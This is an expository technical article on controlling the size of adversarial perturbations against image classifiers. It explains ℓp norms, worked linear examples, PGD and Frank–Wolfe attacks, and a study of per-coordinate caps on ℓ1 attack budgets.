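# Controlling the size of adversarial perturbations: early stopping, norm penalties and constrained optimisation

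## What an adversarial perturbation is and how its size is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, chosen by an attacker to make the model give a wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Most work on the subject concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit the discovery of adversarial examples for image classifiers to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which posed the attack as the optimisation problem of finding the image closest to the original that the classifier puts in a chosen wrong class. In an example from Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L_2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, a network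 correctly labels a photograph as a curly-coated retriever, but adding a faint pattern makes it change the label to microwave. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) mentions a use of the technique outside vision, in which malware writers alter their software until a detector accepts it as legitimate.

A changed label can be treated as an error because the perturbation is limited in size. An attacker with no limit could replace the photograph of the dog with one of a microwave, and the model would be right to change its label. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, state the assumption that the original label should still be correct because the perturbation is small. A claim that a model is robust therefore means little unless it specifies how the perturbation is measured and how large it may be. *From Approximation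 to Emergence* (2026) makes both part of the specification of robustness.

### Scores, margin and decision boundary

Let x be an input, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, such as the red, green and blue intensities of every pixel in a colour image. A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. Many networks also pass the logits through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1 without changing their order.

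The margin L is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. If y is the true class, f_k the score of class k and δ the perturbation, then

L(δ) = f_y(x + δ) − max f_k(x + δ), with the maximum over all k ≠ y.

Suppose a picture of a dog scores 5.1 for "dog", 3.1 for "cat" and 0.4 for "ship". The margin is 5.1 − 3.1 = 2. An attack succeeds when it brings the margin below zero. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is exactly zero and the predicted label changes.

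To estimate an input's distance from the decision boundary, one needs both its margin and the gradient of the margin, which gives the rate at which the margin changes as each coordinate of the input changes. The margin alone is not enough because multiplying every logit by ten makes all the margins ten times larger without changing the labels or moving the boundary. Where the gradient is large, a small change to the input can remove a large margin, so the nearest wrong class need not be the one with the second-highest score. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack of the same name that takes this into account. For each wrong class, the attack divides the gap in scores by the length of the gradient of that gap, then moves the input towards the class with the smallest ratio. For example, a gap of 2 with a gradient of length 1 puts the boundary about 2 units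 away, while a gap of 6 with a gradient of length 10 puts it only about 0.6 units away.

Computing the gradient takes one forward pass through the model, to get the scores, and one backward pass, to get the derivatives. Each pass counts as a query. The backward pass requires the model's architecture and weights, and an attacker who has them has white-box access. Carlini and Wagner consider this assumption conservative but realistic, because an attacker who can only submit inputs and read outputs can train a substitute model, attack that, and transfer the result to the original. Rony and colleagues consider the white-box setting the appropriate one for testing a system against its worst case. Everything below assumes white-box access.

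An attack can also be untargeted, where any wrong class counts as success, or targeted, where only a class chosen in advance does. The choice of target changes the reported size considerably, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. They note that the average for the easiest class can be misleading, because if a model is right on only 80% of inputs, the other 20% need no change and those zeros lower the average. Untargeted tests can also use targets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) steers some runs towards a particular class to guide the search, but counts any misclassification found on the way.

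### Four norms and the conversion between them

The usual measures of size are the ℓp norms of δ:

- ℓ0 is the number of coordinates that change at all.
- ℓ1 is the total change, |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_d|.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²).
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.

ℓ1 and ℓ2 are cases of one formula, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and ℓ∞ is its limit as p grows. ℓ0 is a norm only by courtesy, since doubling a perturbation leaves it the same.

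Comparisons of perturbation sizes can be misleading if the measurements count changes differently or use different pixel scales. Carlini and Wagner count pixels in their ℓ0 figures, so changing all three colours of one pixel counts as 1, whereas counting coordinates gives 3. They also use pixel values from 0 to 1, so changing one greyscale pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. With raw 8-bit values from 0 to 255, the same change gives a distance of 255.

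The choice of norm also affects which perturbation an attack finds. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) computed small perturbations of one image against the VGG-19 image classifier for several values of p. The perturbation was concentrated on a few pixels when p was near 1 and spread over the whole image as p grew.

A number in one norm says little about another norm without the dimension d. Take the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets every intensity move by 8 of the 255 steps of an 8-bit image. If every coordinate moves by exactly ε, the sum of squares is dε² and the ℓ2 norm is ε√d. A 32×32 colour image has d = 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 coordinates, and the ℓ2 norm comes to about 1.74. A 224×224 colour image has 3 × 224², or 150,528, the input dimension in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023),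 and the same change at each coordinate has an ℓ2 norm of about 12.2. In ℓ1 the two figures are 96 and 4,722. The general rule, which Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, use to set comparable budgets, is

εₚ = ε∞ · d^(1/p).

They show that this scaling also keeps the average ratio of image length to perturbation length constant across norms and image sizes.

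An ℓ2 figure can be misleading without the image size and the way the perturbation is spread. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a 32×32 colour image, moves each intensity by about 2.3 of the 255 steps. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image, it moves each by a third of a step, which an 8-bit file cannot store. Concentrated on a single coordinate, it moves that intensity by half its full range. The single-coordinate and even cases are the two extremes of the bound ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞, which holds for any perturbation. For a fixed ℓ2 norm, the largest change to any coordinate can therefore vary by a factor of √d, or about 388 for the larger image.

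A real attack must also keep every coordinate of the changed input in the valid range, a condition called the box constraint and written x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ. For example, an intensity of 0.99 can fall by 8/255 but rise by only 0.01. The figures of 1.74 and 12.2 are therefore upper limits for an attack with a budget of 8/255, and the attack may not reach them on an image with many pure black or white pixels.

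The budget of 8/255 remains in use. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) applies it to models that answer questions about images, after a sweep over 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps of 255, and makes no claim that the change is invisible. Whether 8/255 is small is partly a fact about the data. Risse and colleagues measured the distance between the closest pair of images from different classes in several collections, which gives an idea of how far an image must move before its correct label changes:

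| Data set | Coordinates | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | Smallest ℓ2 distance | Smallest ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 0.88 | 3.03 | 19.16 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 0.27 | 3.61 | 130.77 |
| German Traffic Signs | 3,072 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 31.46 |

They conclude that robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is reasonable to expect on the digits and impossible on the traffic signs. The limit is a little stricter than the table suggests, because the point halfway between two images is half their distance from each, and a classifier can give it only one label. For the closest pair of traffic signs, half the distance is about 0.035, or 9/255, so the usual budget of 8/255 is close to the most that any classifier could withstand on both images.

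### Two problems, two questions

An attacker wants to cause a wrong answer with a small change to the input. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) formulates this as a problem with two objectives, minimising both the loss L(δ) and the perturbation size ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to the box constraint. The objectives conflict because a larger perturbation can push the input deeper into the wrong class, while shrinking it makes the error less confident or removes it. No single δ is best for both, so an attack has to fix one objective and optimise the other.

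A fixed-budget attack fixes the size:

minimise L(δ) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

It measures how badly the model can go wrong when the input changes by at most ε. If the lowest margin is still positive, no permitted perturbation fools the model on this input. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly even under attack with perturbations no larger than ε. Implementations often replace the margin with another loss. Rony and colleagues, for example, state the problem as minimising the probability of the true class.

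A minimum-norm attack fixes the error:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to L(δ) < 0 and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model fail on a given input. This gives more information than a fixed-budget attack, which only tests whether a perturbation can succeed within one budget ε. If the smallest successful perturbation has norm 0.4, the model can be made to fail on that input only at budgets of 0.4 or more. Running a minimum-norm attack once on each test input therefore gives robust accuracy at every budget, which can be plotted as the robustness–perturbation curve.

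The minimum-norm problem is harder to solve than the fixed-budget problem. As Rony and colleagues point out, both constraints of the fixed-budget problem concern δ alone, so an attack can take a step and then move the result back to a permitted point. The minimum-norm problem has a constraint on the model's prediction, and for a neural network there is no simple formula for the nearest input with a different label. Practical attacks search for that input with gradients and may stop at a perturbation larger than necessary. Scionis and colleagues therefore treat the norm that an attack returns as an upper bound on the true minimum. A failed fixed-budget attack is also inconclusive, because the model may be robust at ε or the attack may have missed a perturbation that exists.

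### A two-coordinate example with exact answers

For a linear classifier the smallest perturbations have exact formulas, which makes it a good place to check what an attack does. Nor is the linear case an artificial one, since *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same problem as deep networks. Take an input with two coordinates, x = (0.5, 0.5), both confined to [0, 1], and let the margin be

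L(δ) = 2 − (3δ₁ + 4δ₂).

The unperturbed input has a margin of 2, so the model classifies it correctly. The gradient of the margin is (−3, −4) everywhere, so raising the first coordinate lowers the margin at a rate of 3, and raising the second lowers it at a rate of 4. To reach the decision boundary, the attacker needs 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ = 2. The box allows each coordinate to move by at most 0.5 in either direction.

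We can find the smallest such δ using the dual norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm ‖w‖∗ of a vector w as the largest value |w · δ| can take when ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. For w = (3, 4), this is the most margin that one unit of perturbation can remove, so removing a margin of 2 takes at least 2/‖w‖∗ units. The dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ2 is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other.

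In ℓ2 the dual norm of w is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the smallest perturbation has norm 2/5 = 0.4. This perturbation is δ = (0.24, 0.32), which points along w.

In ℓ∞ the dual norm is 3 + 4 = 7, so the minimum perturbation size is 2/7, about 0.286. Both coordinates move by this amount, δ = (2/7, 2/7), because ℓ∞ measures only the largest change, and moving the second coordinate as far as the first does not increase it.

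In ℓ1 the dual norm is the larger of 3 and 4, so the smallest perturbation has size 2/4 = 0.5. It changes only the coordinate with the higher rate, so δ = (0, 0.5).

Risse and colleagues prove the general result: for a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, the smallest ℓp change that reaches the boundary is |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖_q. In the example, each of the three solutions is best in its own norm and in no other:

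| Perturbation | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.24, 0.32) | 0.56 | **0.40** | 0.32 |
| (2/7, 2/7) | 0.571 | 0.404 | **0.286** |
| (0, 0.5) | **0.50** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These perturbations only reach the boundary, where the two classes tie, so a wrong label requires a slightly larger change. DeepFool multiplies its final perturbation by 1.02, which in the ℓ2 case gives a norm of 0.408 and a margin of −0.04. This scaling fails on the ℓ1 solution because the perturbed input's second coordinate is already at 1, the edge of the box, and 2% more would take it to 1.01. The attacker has to change the first coordinate as well, for instance with δ = (0.01, 0.5), which has an ℓ1 norm of 0.51 and a margin of −0.03. Successful perturbations can therefore have norms arbitrarily close to 0.4, 2/7 and 0.5, which are the minima in this sense. The edge of the box also affects the ℓ0 case, where changing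 one coordinate is enough to reach the boundary but crossing it requires changing both.

For the same input, whether a fixed-budget attack succeeds can depend on the norm. With ε = 0.3 in ℓ2, the attacker can reduce the margin by at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5, so the attack fails. With ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞, the attacker can reduce the margin by 2.1, and the attack succeeds. The example also shows the conflict between increasing the error and keeping the perturbation small. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the lowest margin is −0.5, at δ = (0.3, 0.4). This perturbation is 0.1 longer than the smallest successful one and lowers the margin by a further 0.5. Both perturbations are correct solutions to their respective problems, but a tester who used the fixed-budget attack to find the smallest change would report 0.5 instead of 0.4.

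A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so the formula holds only approximately. Franceschi and colleagues show that when the boundary is nearly flat close to the input, the gradient at the nearest boundary point takes the place of w. DeepFool likewise treats the model as linear around the current point, moves to the boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy procedure isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but in their tests it usually found smaller ones than the methods they compared it with.

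The linear picture also explains why such small changes work on large inputs. An attacker matches the direction of δ to the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the contributions of the coordinates then add up, whereas those of random noise would largely cancel. For a linear classifier with randomly chosen weights, Franceschi and colleagues find that random ℓ2 noise has to be longer than the worst-case perturbation by a factor of order √d, which is 388 for a 224×224 colour image, up to a constant. A model that withstands random noise of a given norm may still fail under an adversarial perturbation hundreds of times shorter.

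### Four ways to control the size

Attacks on real networks have no exact formula, so they must control the size of δ as they search. Projection sets a limit ε, and whenever a step takes the perturbation past it, the attack replaces the perturbation with the nearest point within the limit. Early stopping ends the search once the label changes, because further steps could enlarge the perturbation or push it deeper into the wrong class. A norm penalty adds the size of δ to the loss, with a weight that balances size against misclassification. The attack in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) searched for a suitable weight. An adaptive norm constraint needs no such weight. At each step, the method of Rony and colleagues shrinks the permitted norm if the input is misclassified and increases it otherwise, so the search closes in on the decision boundary from both sides.

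## Keeping the perturbation inside a fixed budget by projection

The simplest fixed-budget attack takes a single step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's training loss J at the input, keeps only the sign of each coordinate, and moves every coordinate by ε in that direction:

δ = ε · sign(∇J(x)).

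The loss J is normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. Raising the loss lowers that probability, which has much the same effect as lowering the margin. Keeping only the sign of the gradient suits an ℓ∞ limit, which lets every coordinate move the full distance ε at once. In the two-coordinate example with ε = 0.3, the step gives δ = (0.3, 0.3) and a margin of −0.1, the lowest that this limit allows.

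*Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out that in FGSM, ε is both the limit and the amount by which every coordinate moves. The only exceptions are coordinates that the attacker clips because they would leave the valid range. Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM is meant to be fast and should not be expected to produce minimal perturbations.

A single step works poorly when the loss is curved. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that FGSM caused an error rate of about 63–69% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for ε between 2/255 and 32/255. The sixteenfold increase in budget made little difference, presumably because the gradient at x describes the loss only near x. A single step is even less effective for targeted attacks. In *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Chen, Zhou and colleagues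 gave each of 250 ImageNet photographs a random target class and allowed an ℓ∞ change of 0.05, and FGSM reached the target on 1.2% of them.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio addressed this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) by taking several smaller sign steps, recomputing the gradient each time, and clipping the result back to the limit ε. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Madry and colleagues, showed that this iterated sign attack is almost the same as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard tool of constrained optimisation. Textbook PGD steps along the gradient itself rather than its sign. According to Chen and colleagues, attackers prefer the sign because the gradient near a correctly classified image is small. Raw gradient steps therefore barely change the image, and a multiplier large enough to help soon pushes the perturbation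 past the limit, after which the projection holds it in place. In their targeted test, PGD succeeded on every image, after 8.7 steps on average.

### One iteration, and the projection for each norm

PGD starts from some permitted perturbation δ and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ, which costs two queries.
2. Step to u = δ + α·s, where α is the step size and s the direction. In ℓ∞ the direction is sign(g), and in ℓ2 it is g/‖g‖₂.
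3. Replace u by its projection z, the nearest permitted perturbation, and continue from there.

"Nearest" refers to Euclidean distance, whichever norm sets the budget. If we leave the box constraint aside for a moment, the projections are:

- ℓ∞: clip each coordinate, zᵢ = min(max(uᵢ, −ε), ε).
- ℓ2: shrink the whole vector if it is too long, z = u · min(1, ε/‖u‖₂).
- ℓ1: shrink every coordinate by the same amount λ and stop at zero, zᵢ = sign(uᵢ) · max(|uᵢ| − λ, 0).
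- ℓ0: keep the ε largest coordinates and set the others to zero.

The ℓ1 operation is called soft-thresholding. If u is already within the budget, λ is zero; otherwise λ is the value that reduces the total change to exactly ε. For example, if u = (0.1, 0.6) and ε = 0.5, then λ is 0.1 and the projection is (0, 0.5). The projection sets the smaller change to zero, which is why ℓ1 attacks alter few coordinates. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, point out that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ have closed-form projections, while ℓ1 needs a specialised procedure because λ has to be found first.

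The box constraint is easy to add in ℓ∞. Both constraints confine each coordinate to an interval, so the attacker clips uᵢ to the overlap, from max(−ε, −xᵢ) to min(ε, 1 − xᵢ). In ℓ2, a common shortcut is to shrink the perturbation to fit the budget and then clip it to the box, as Rony and colleagues do in their attack. The result always satisfies both constraints, because clipping to the box never increases the change to any coordinate, but it may not be the nearest point that does, and it can leave some of the budget unused.

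In ℓ1, the same shortcut can make the attack fail. Take the two-coordinate example with an ℓ1 budget of 0.6, and suppose a step reaches u = (0.2, 0.8). Soft-thresholding gives (0, 0.6), and clipping to the box then gives (0, 0.5), where the margin is zero and the two classes tie. The true projection onto both constraints is (0.1, 0.5), which is closer to u, uses the full budget and has a margin of −0.3.

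Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, give the general recipe. The joint projection is a soft threshold followed by a clip,

zᵢ = clip(sign(uᵢ) · max(|uᵢ| − λ, 0), ℓᵢ, hᵢ),

where ℓᵢ and hᵢ are the lowest and highest changes allowed at coordinate i. The difference from the shortcut is that λ now has to make the total equal to ε after the clip. That total never rises as λ grows, so the attacker can find λ by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to the largest |uᵢ|. Shirian and colleagues use 32 halvings.

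The step also needs adapting to ℓ1. For a linear loss, the best ℓ1 step changes only one coordinate, which is slow on an image with thousands of them, while a sign step changes them all equally. SLIDE, a version of PGD for ℓ1, steps along only the 1% of coordinates with the largest gradients.

### Step size, number of iterations and starting point

A coordinate can move by at most αT in T steps of size α, so αT should exceed ε. It must exceed 2ε if a coordinate that has gone to the wrong end of its range is to reach the other end. Within these limits, testers mostly choose the step size by trial. Chen and colleagues used a grid search to choose α = 0.1 for ε = 0.3 on handwritten digits and α = 0.03 for ε = 0.05 on ImageNet. Steps of this size reach the limit in two or three iterations. Smaller steps follow a curved loss more closely but need more queries.

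The number of iterations needed depends on the model. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) warns that a strong PGD attack may need a limit of thousands of iterations to estimate robustness accurately. Shirian and colleagues use 100 iterations in their main runs.

The simplest starting point is δ = 0. Many testers add a random start, originally to deal with gradient masking. Adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples, can cause this by leaving the gradient at the original input uninformative while adversarial examples still exist nearby. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a variant of FGSM that adds randomness to get around it. Random starts are also useful for any network because the problem is nonconvex. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes that this makes the exact optimum very difficult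 to find, and different starts can end in different places. The tester therefore runs the attack several times and counts an input as robust only if every run fails. In one control, Shirian and colleagues raised the number of starts from one to five for an ℓ1 attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the success rate rose from 95.6% to 98.1%. At 100 steps per start and two queries per step, five starts require 1,000 queries per image.

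A random start makes the perturbation large before the attack takes its first step. If each of the d coordinates starts at a uniformly random value between −ε and ε, the initial ℓ2 norm is about ε√(d/3), which is 58% of the maximum within those bounds. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) aim for an imperceptible change in *PGD-Imp*, and they start their own attack from the unperturbed image.

### Where the budgets come from

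The usual values of ε are conventions. Korotkova and Katrutsa say the budget depends on the data and is typically aligned with the pixel scale, and the values in use (2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255) are round numbers on that scale. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, use 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues use the same value on much larger photographs and call it a typical setting. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* also uses it on vision-language models.

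A budget that is familiar in one norm can be misleading in another. Korotkova and Katrutsa test ℓ1 budgets from 8/255 to 64/255 on CIFAR-10. In ℓ1, a budget of 8/255 limits the total change to the image, so it is enough to change one intensity by 8 steps. In ℓ∞, the same budget applies to each intensity separately, so the changes can total about 96. Shirian and colleagues use ℓ1 budgets of 2 and 4 on CIFAR-10 and 10 and 20 on ImageNet. Their budget of 2 is about eight times the largest that Korotkova and Katrutsa use on CIFAR-10.

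A budget is only useful if the attack sometimes fails at it. Li and colleagues found that PGD at 2/255 succeeded on 100% of images against ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier with no special defence. Testing such models at 8/255 would give them all a robust accuracy of zero, so it couldn't rank them. Shirian and colleagues choose budgets for adversarially trained models so that the attack's success is neither negligible nor total, and go up to an ℓ1 budget of 255 for one ImageNet model. For a tester with no fixed requirement, trying several values of ε is better than reusing one from earlier work.

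### Why PGD uses most of what it may use

PGD's objective does not reward smaller perturbations. The loss measures how wrong the model is, and ε only limits the perturbation's size, so the attack continues to maximise the loss after the label has changed. For a linear model, the perturbation that causes the worst error always lies at the edge of the permitted set.

In the two-coordinate example, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and steps of 0.15, every step points along (0.6, 0.8). The norm of δ grows from 0.15 to 0.30 and then to 0.45, where the margin is −0.25 and the attack has succeeded. The next step takes the norm to 0.60, and projection reduces it to 0.50. Every later step also leaves the permitted set, and projection returns δ to (0.3, 0.4), the fixed-budget solution found earlier. Any norm above 0.4 in this direction is enough for the attack to succeed, and stopping at the first success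 would have given a norm of 0.45.

PGD perturbations also use almost the whole budget on real networks. In tests by Chen and colleagues, successful perturbations had an average ℓ∞ size of 0.049 out of a permitted 0.05 on ImageNet, and 0.277 out of 0.3 on handwritten digits. A large step makes this almost automatic. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts remark that it can also trivially drive the ℓ2 norm to its maximum of ε√d, because the projection clips every coordinate to plus or minus ε.

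Smaller steps reduce the perturbation's norm even without a stopping rule. Li and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps on ResNet-50 with ε = 2/255 and got a mean ℓ2 norm of 2.44. When they chose step sizes that added up to ε, so no projection was needed, the mean norm fell to 1.75 with a success rate of 99.9%. With such steps, a coordinate reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. Coordinates whose gradient changes sign end up closer to zero, and these presumably matter least to the attack.

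### Frank–Wolfe attacks

If the projection is what pushes perturbations to the edge, an attack without one might produce smaller changes. This was the idea behind the attack of Chen and colleagues, which adapts an optimisation method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956. At each step the attacker finds the permitted perturbation v that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear, and moves a fraction γ of the way towards it:

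δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γv.

Since δ and v are both within the budget, any point between them is too. The target v has a simple formula in each norm: ε·sign(g) in ℓ∞, ε·g/‖g‖₂ in ℓ2, and in ℓ1 a change of ε at the single coordinate with the largest gradient. With γ = 1, one step in ℓ∞ is FGSM. For images the attacker still has to clip to the box. Chen and colleagues argue that the factor (1 − γ) keeps the perturbation small by shrinking it towards zero at every step.

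On ImageNet with ε = 0.05, the Frank–Wolfe attack succeeded on every image with an average ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.019, compared with 0.049 for PGD. The gap was much narrower on handwritten digits, where Frank–Wolfe averaged 0.256 and PGD 0.277.

The settings explain much of the ImageNet gap. The Frank–Wolfe attack used γ = 0.1 and finished after 4.8 steps on average. If the gradient signs stay the same, k steps take a coordinate to ε(1 − 0.9ᵏ), which for k = 4.8 is 0.020, almost exactly the reported perturbation size. The attack therefore ended well short of the limit, while PGD, with steps of 0.03, reached it on the second step. On the digits, where γ was 0.5, Frank–Wolfe lost most of its advantage. A fair test would give PGD equally small steps.

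The linear example leads to the same conclusion. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the Frank–Wolfe perturbation first crosses the boundary at step 16, with a norm of 0.407. If the attacker continues past that step, the norm grows towards 0.5, because v is (0.3, 0.4) at every step.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts provide direct evidence against the idea. They ran 20-step Frank–Wolfe attacks at 8/255 in ℓ∞ on three network architectures, each with and without adversarial training, and found perturbations close to the ℓ∞ maximum in every case. Their recommended schedule begins with γ = 1, so the first step uses the whole budget, and a coordinate whose gradient never changes sign stays at the limit.

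The ℓ2 norm of the same perturbations, however, was well below ε√d on ordinary models and nearly equal to it on adversarially trained ones. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts explain this by proving that the final perturbation is a weighted average of the signed gradients along the path, which cancel where they disagree. If two equally weighted steps disagree on a quarter of the coordinates, those coordinates return to zero and the ℓ2 norm falls to √0.75, or 87%, of the maximum. The signs hardly change on an adversarially trained model, so the norm stays near its maximum on the models whose robustness a tester most wants to measure.

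Frank–Wolfe attacks make more sense in ℓ1, where they avoid the awkward projection and each step changes only one coordinate. Korotkova and Katrutsa compared ten-step attacks on a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ1 budget of 64/255. The Frank–Wolfe attack changed 2.8 coordinates on average and took about 13 milliseconds per image, while PGD changed 2,957 and took 1,305 milliseconds. Neither attack reduced accuracy much, from 94.4% to 92.1% under Frank–Wolfe and to 94.2% under PGD. The number of coordinates PGD changed also suggests that its step was unsuitable, since the projection's soft threshold normally removes small changes but removed almost none here. The steps may have been too small to reach the limit, or they may have been sign steps, which make all the changes equal in size. The study is good evidence that the Frank–Wolfe attack is faster and changes fewer coordinates, but it did not measure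 whether successful perturbations were smaller.

### Adding a cap to an ℓ1 budget

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change and leaves the attack free to concentrate it on a few coordinates. In October 2026 Shirian and colleagues measured how much the success of ℓ1 attacks depends on that freedom. They kept the budget B and added a cap c on each coordinate:

‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, |δᵢ| ≤ c, x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

They applied this to three attacks: APGD-L1, a form of PGD that adapts its own step size; SLIDE; and FMN-L1, a minimum-norm attack that changes its permitted norm during the search. In the capped runs they replaced each attack's projection with the exact joint one and changed nothing else. They ran each attack on six ordinary classifiers, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet, so there were 18 settings, each pairing one attack with one classifier. The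 budget was 4 on the CIFAR images and 20 on ImageNet. For each setting they tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 and chose the tightest that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate.

The table gives the selected cap in steps of 255, then the success rate in per cent without and with that cap.

| Data and model | APGD-L1 | SLIDE | FMN-L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16: 96.0 → 92.7 | 32: 90.8 → 88.6 | 16: 96.0 → 92.3 |
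| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8: 96.9 → 93.0 | 32: 89.3 → 88.1 | 16: 96.4 → 95.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8: 97.5 → 93.9 | 32: 93.3 → 91.8 | 8: 96.2 → 92.4 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 2: 97.4 → 98.3 | 8: 91.4 → 87.3 | 2: 92.2 → 89.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4: 89.0 → 85.0 | 8: 86.3 → 83.4 | 8: 89.7 → 88.8 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4: 63.5 → 67.3 | 8: 71.1 → 68.3 | 16: 76.0 → 74.0 |

All 18 settings met the criterion at a cap of 32/255 or less. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success, while the largest change to any coordinate fell by a median of 80%. The 97% is partly a result of the selection rule, which excludes caps that keep less than 95% of uncapped success. The median selected cap, 8/255, is more informative. When Shirian and colleagues required 99% instead, the median cap rose to 32/255.

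These caps leave plenty of room to spread the change. An attack with a budget of 20 and a cap of 4/255 can use its whole budget on 1,275 coordinates, which is under 1% of those in a 224×224 colour image.

In two settings the cap raised the success rate. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed some that worked. The clearest case is APGD-L1 on ViT-B/16, which succeeded on 63.5% of images uncapped and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. The selected cap of 4/255 kept only 85% of that higher success rate. On ResNet-50, APGD-L1 did better with a cap of 64/255 than without one, by 4 points after one run and 2 points after five, so more searching closed part of the gap. The percentages therefore describe particular attacks with a limited number of steps. Comparing SLIDE's figures requires extra caution because its uncapped runs used its original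 projection and its capped runs used the exact one.

A capped attack might look less concentrated only because its perturbations have a smaller ℓ1 norm. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues took each successful capped perturbation from APGD-L1 and SLIDE and reran the uncapped attack with the same ℓ1 norm. For APGD-L1 on ResNet-50, the median of the largest change to any coordinate was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it. They also report the effective support, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals k when k coordinates change by the same amount. It was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it. At a fixed ℓ1 norm, the ℓ2 norm is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective support, so the capped perturbations had about a third of the ℓ2 norm of the uncapped ones.

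Shirian and colleagues also compared the images with LPIPS and DISTS, two measures of visual difference learned by neural networks. On ResNet-50, the cap of 4/255 lowered APGD-L1's median LPIPS from 0.0155 to 0.0049 and its DISTS from 0.0194 to 0.0074. A cap of 8/255 lowered LPIPS by 26% for SLIDE and 38% for FMN-L1. Both measures also fell on the images where the capped and uncapped attacks both succeeded. No people judged the images, so the result concerns only these two measures. Without a cap, FMN-L1 had a median LPIPS of 0.0041, lower than APGD-L1 with one, so searching for a small perturbation seems to have limited visual difference at least as much as spreading out a large one.

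Results were less predictable for adversarially trained models. Against a model trained against ℓ1 attacks, APGD-L1 kept at least 95% of its uncapped success with a cap of 32/255. Against two models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, it fell below 95% at every cap in the grid, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Training against small changes everywhere may leave models still vulnerable to large changes at a few coordinates, which would explain this result, but the study did not test that explanation.

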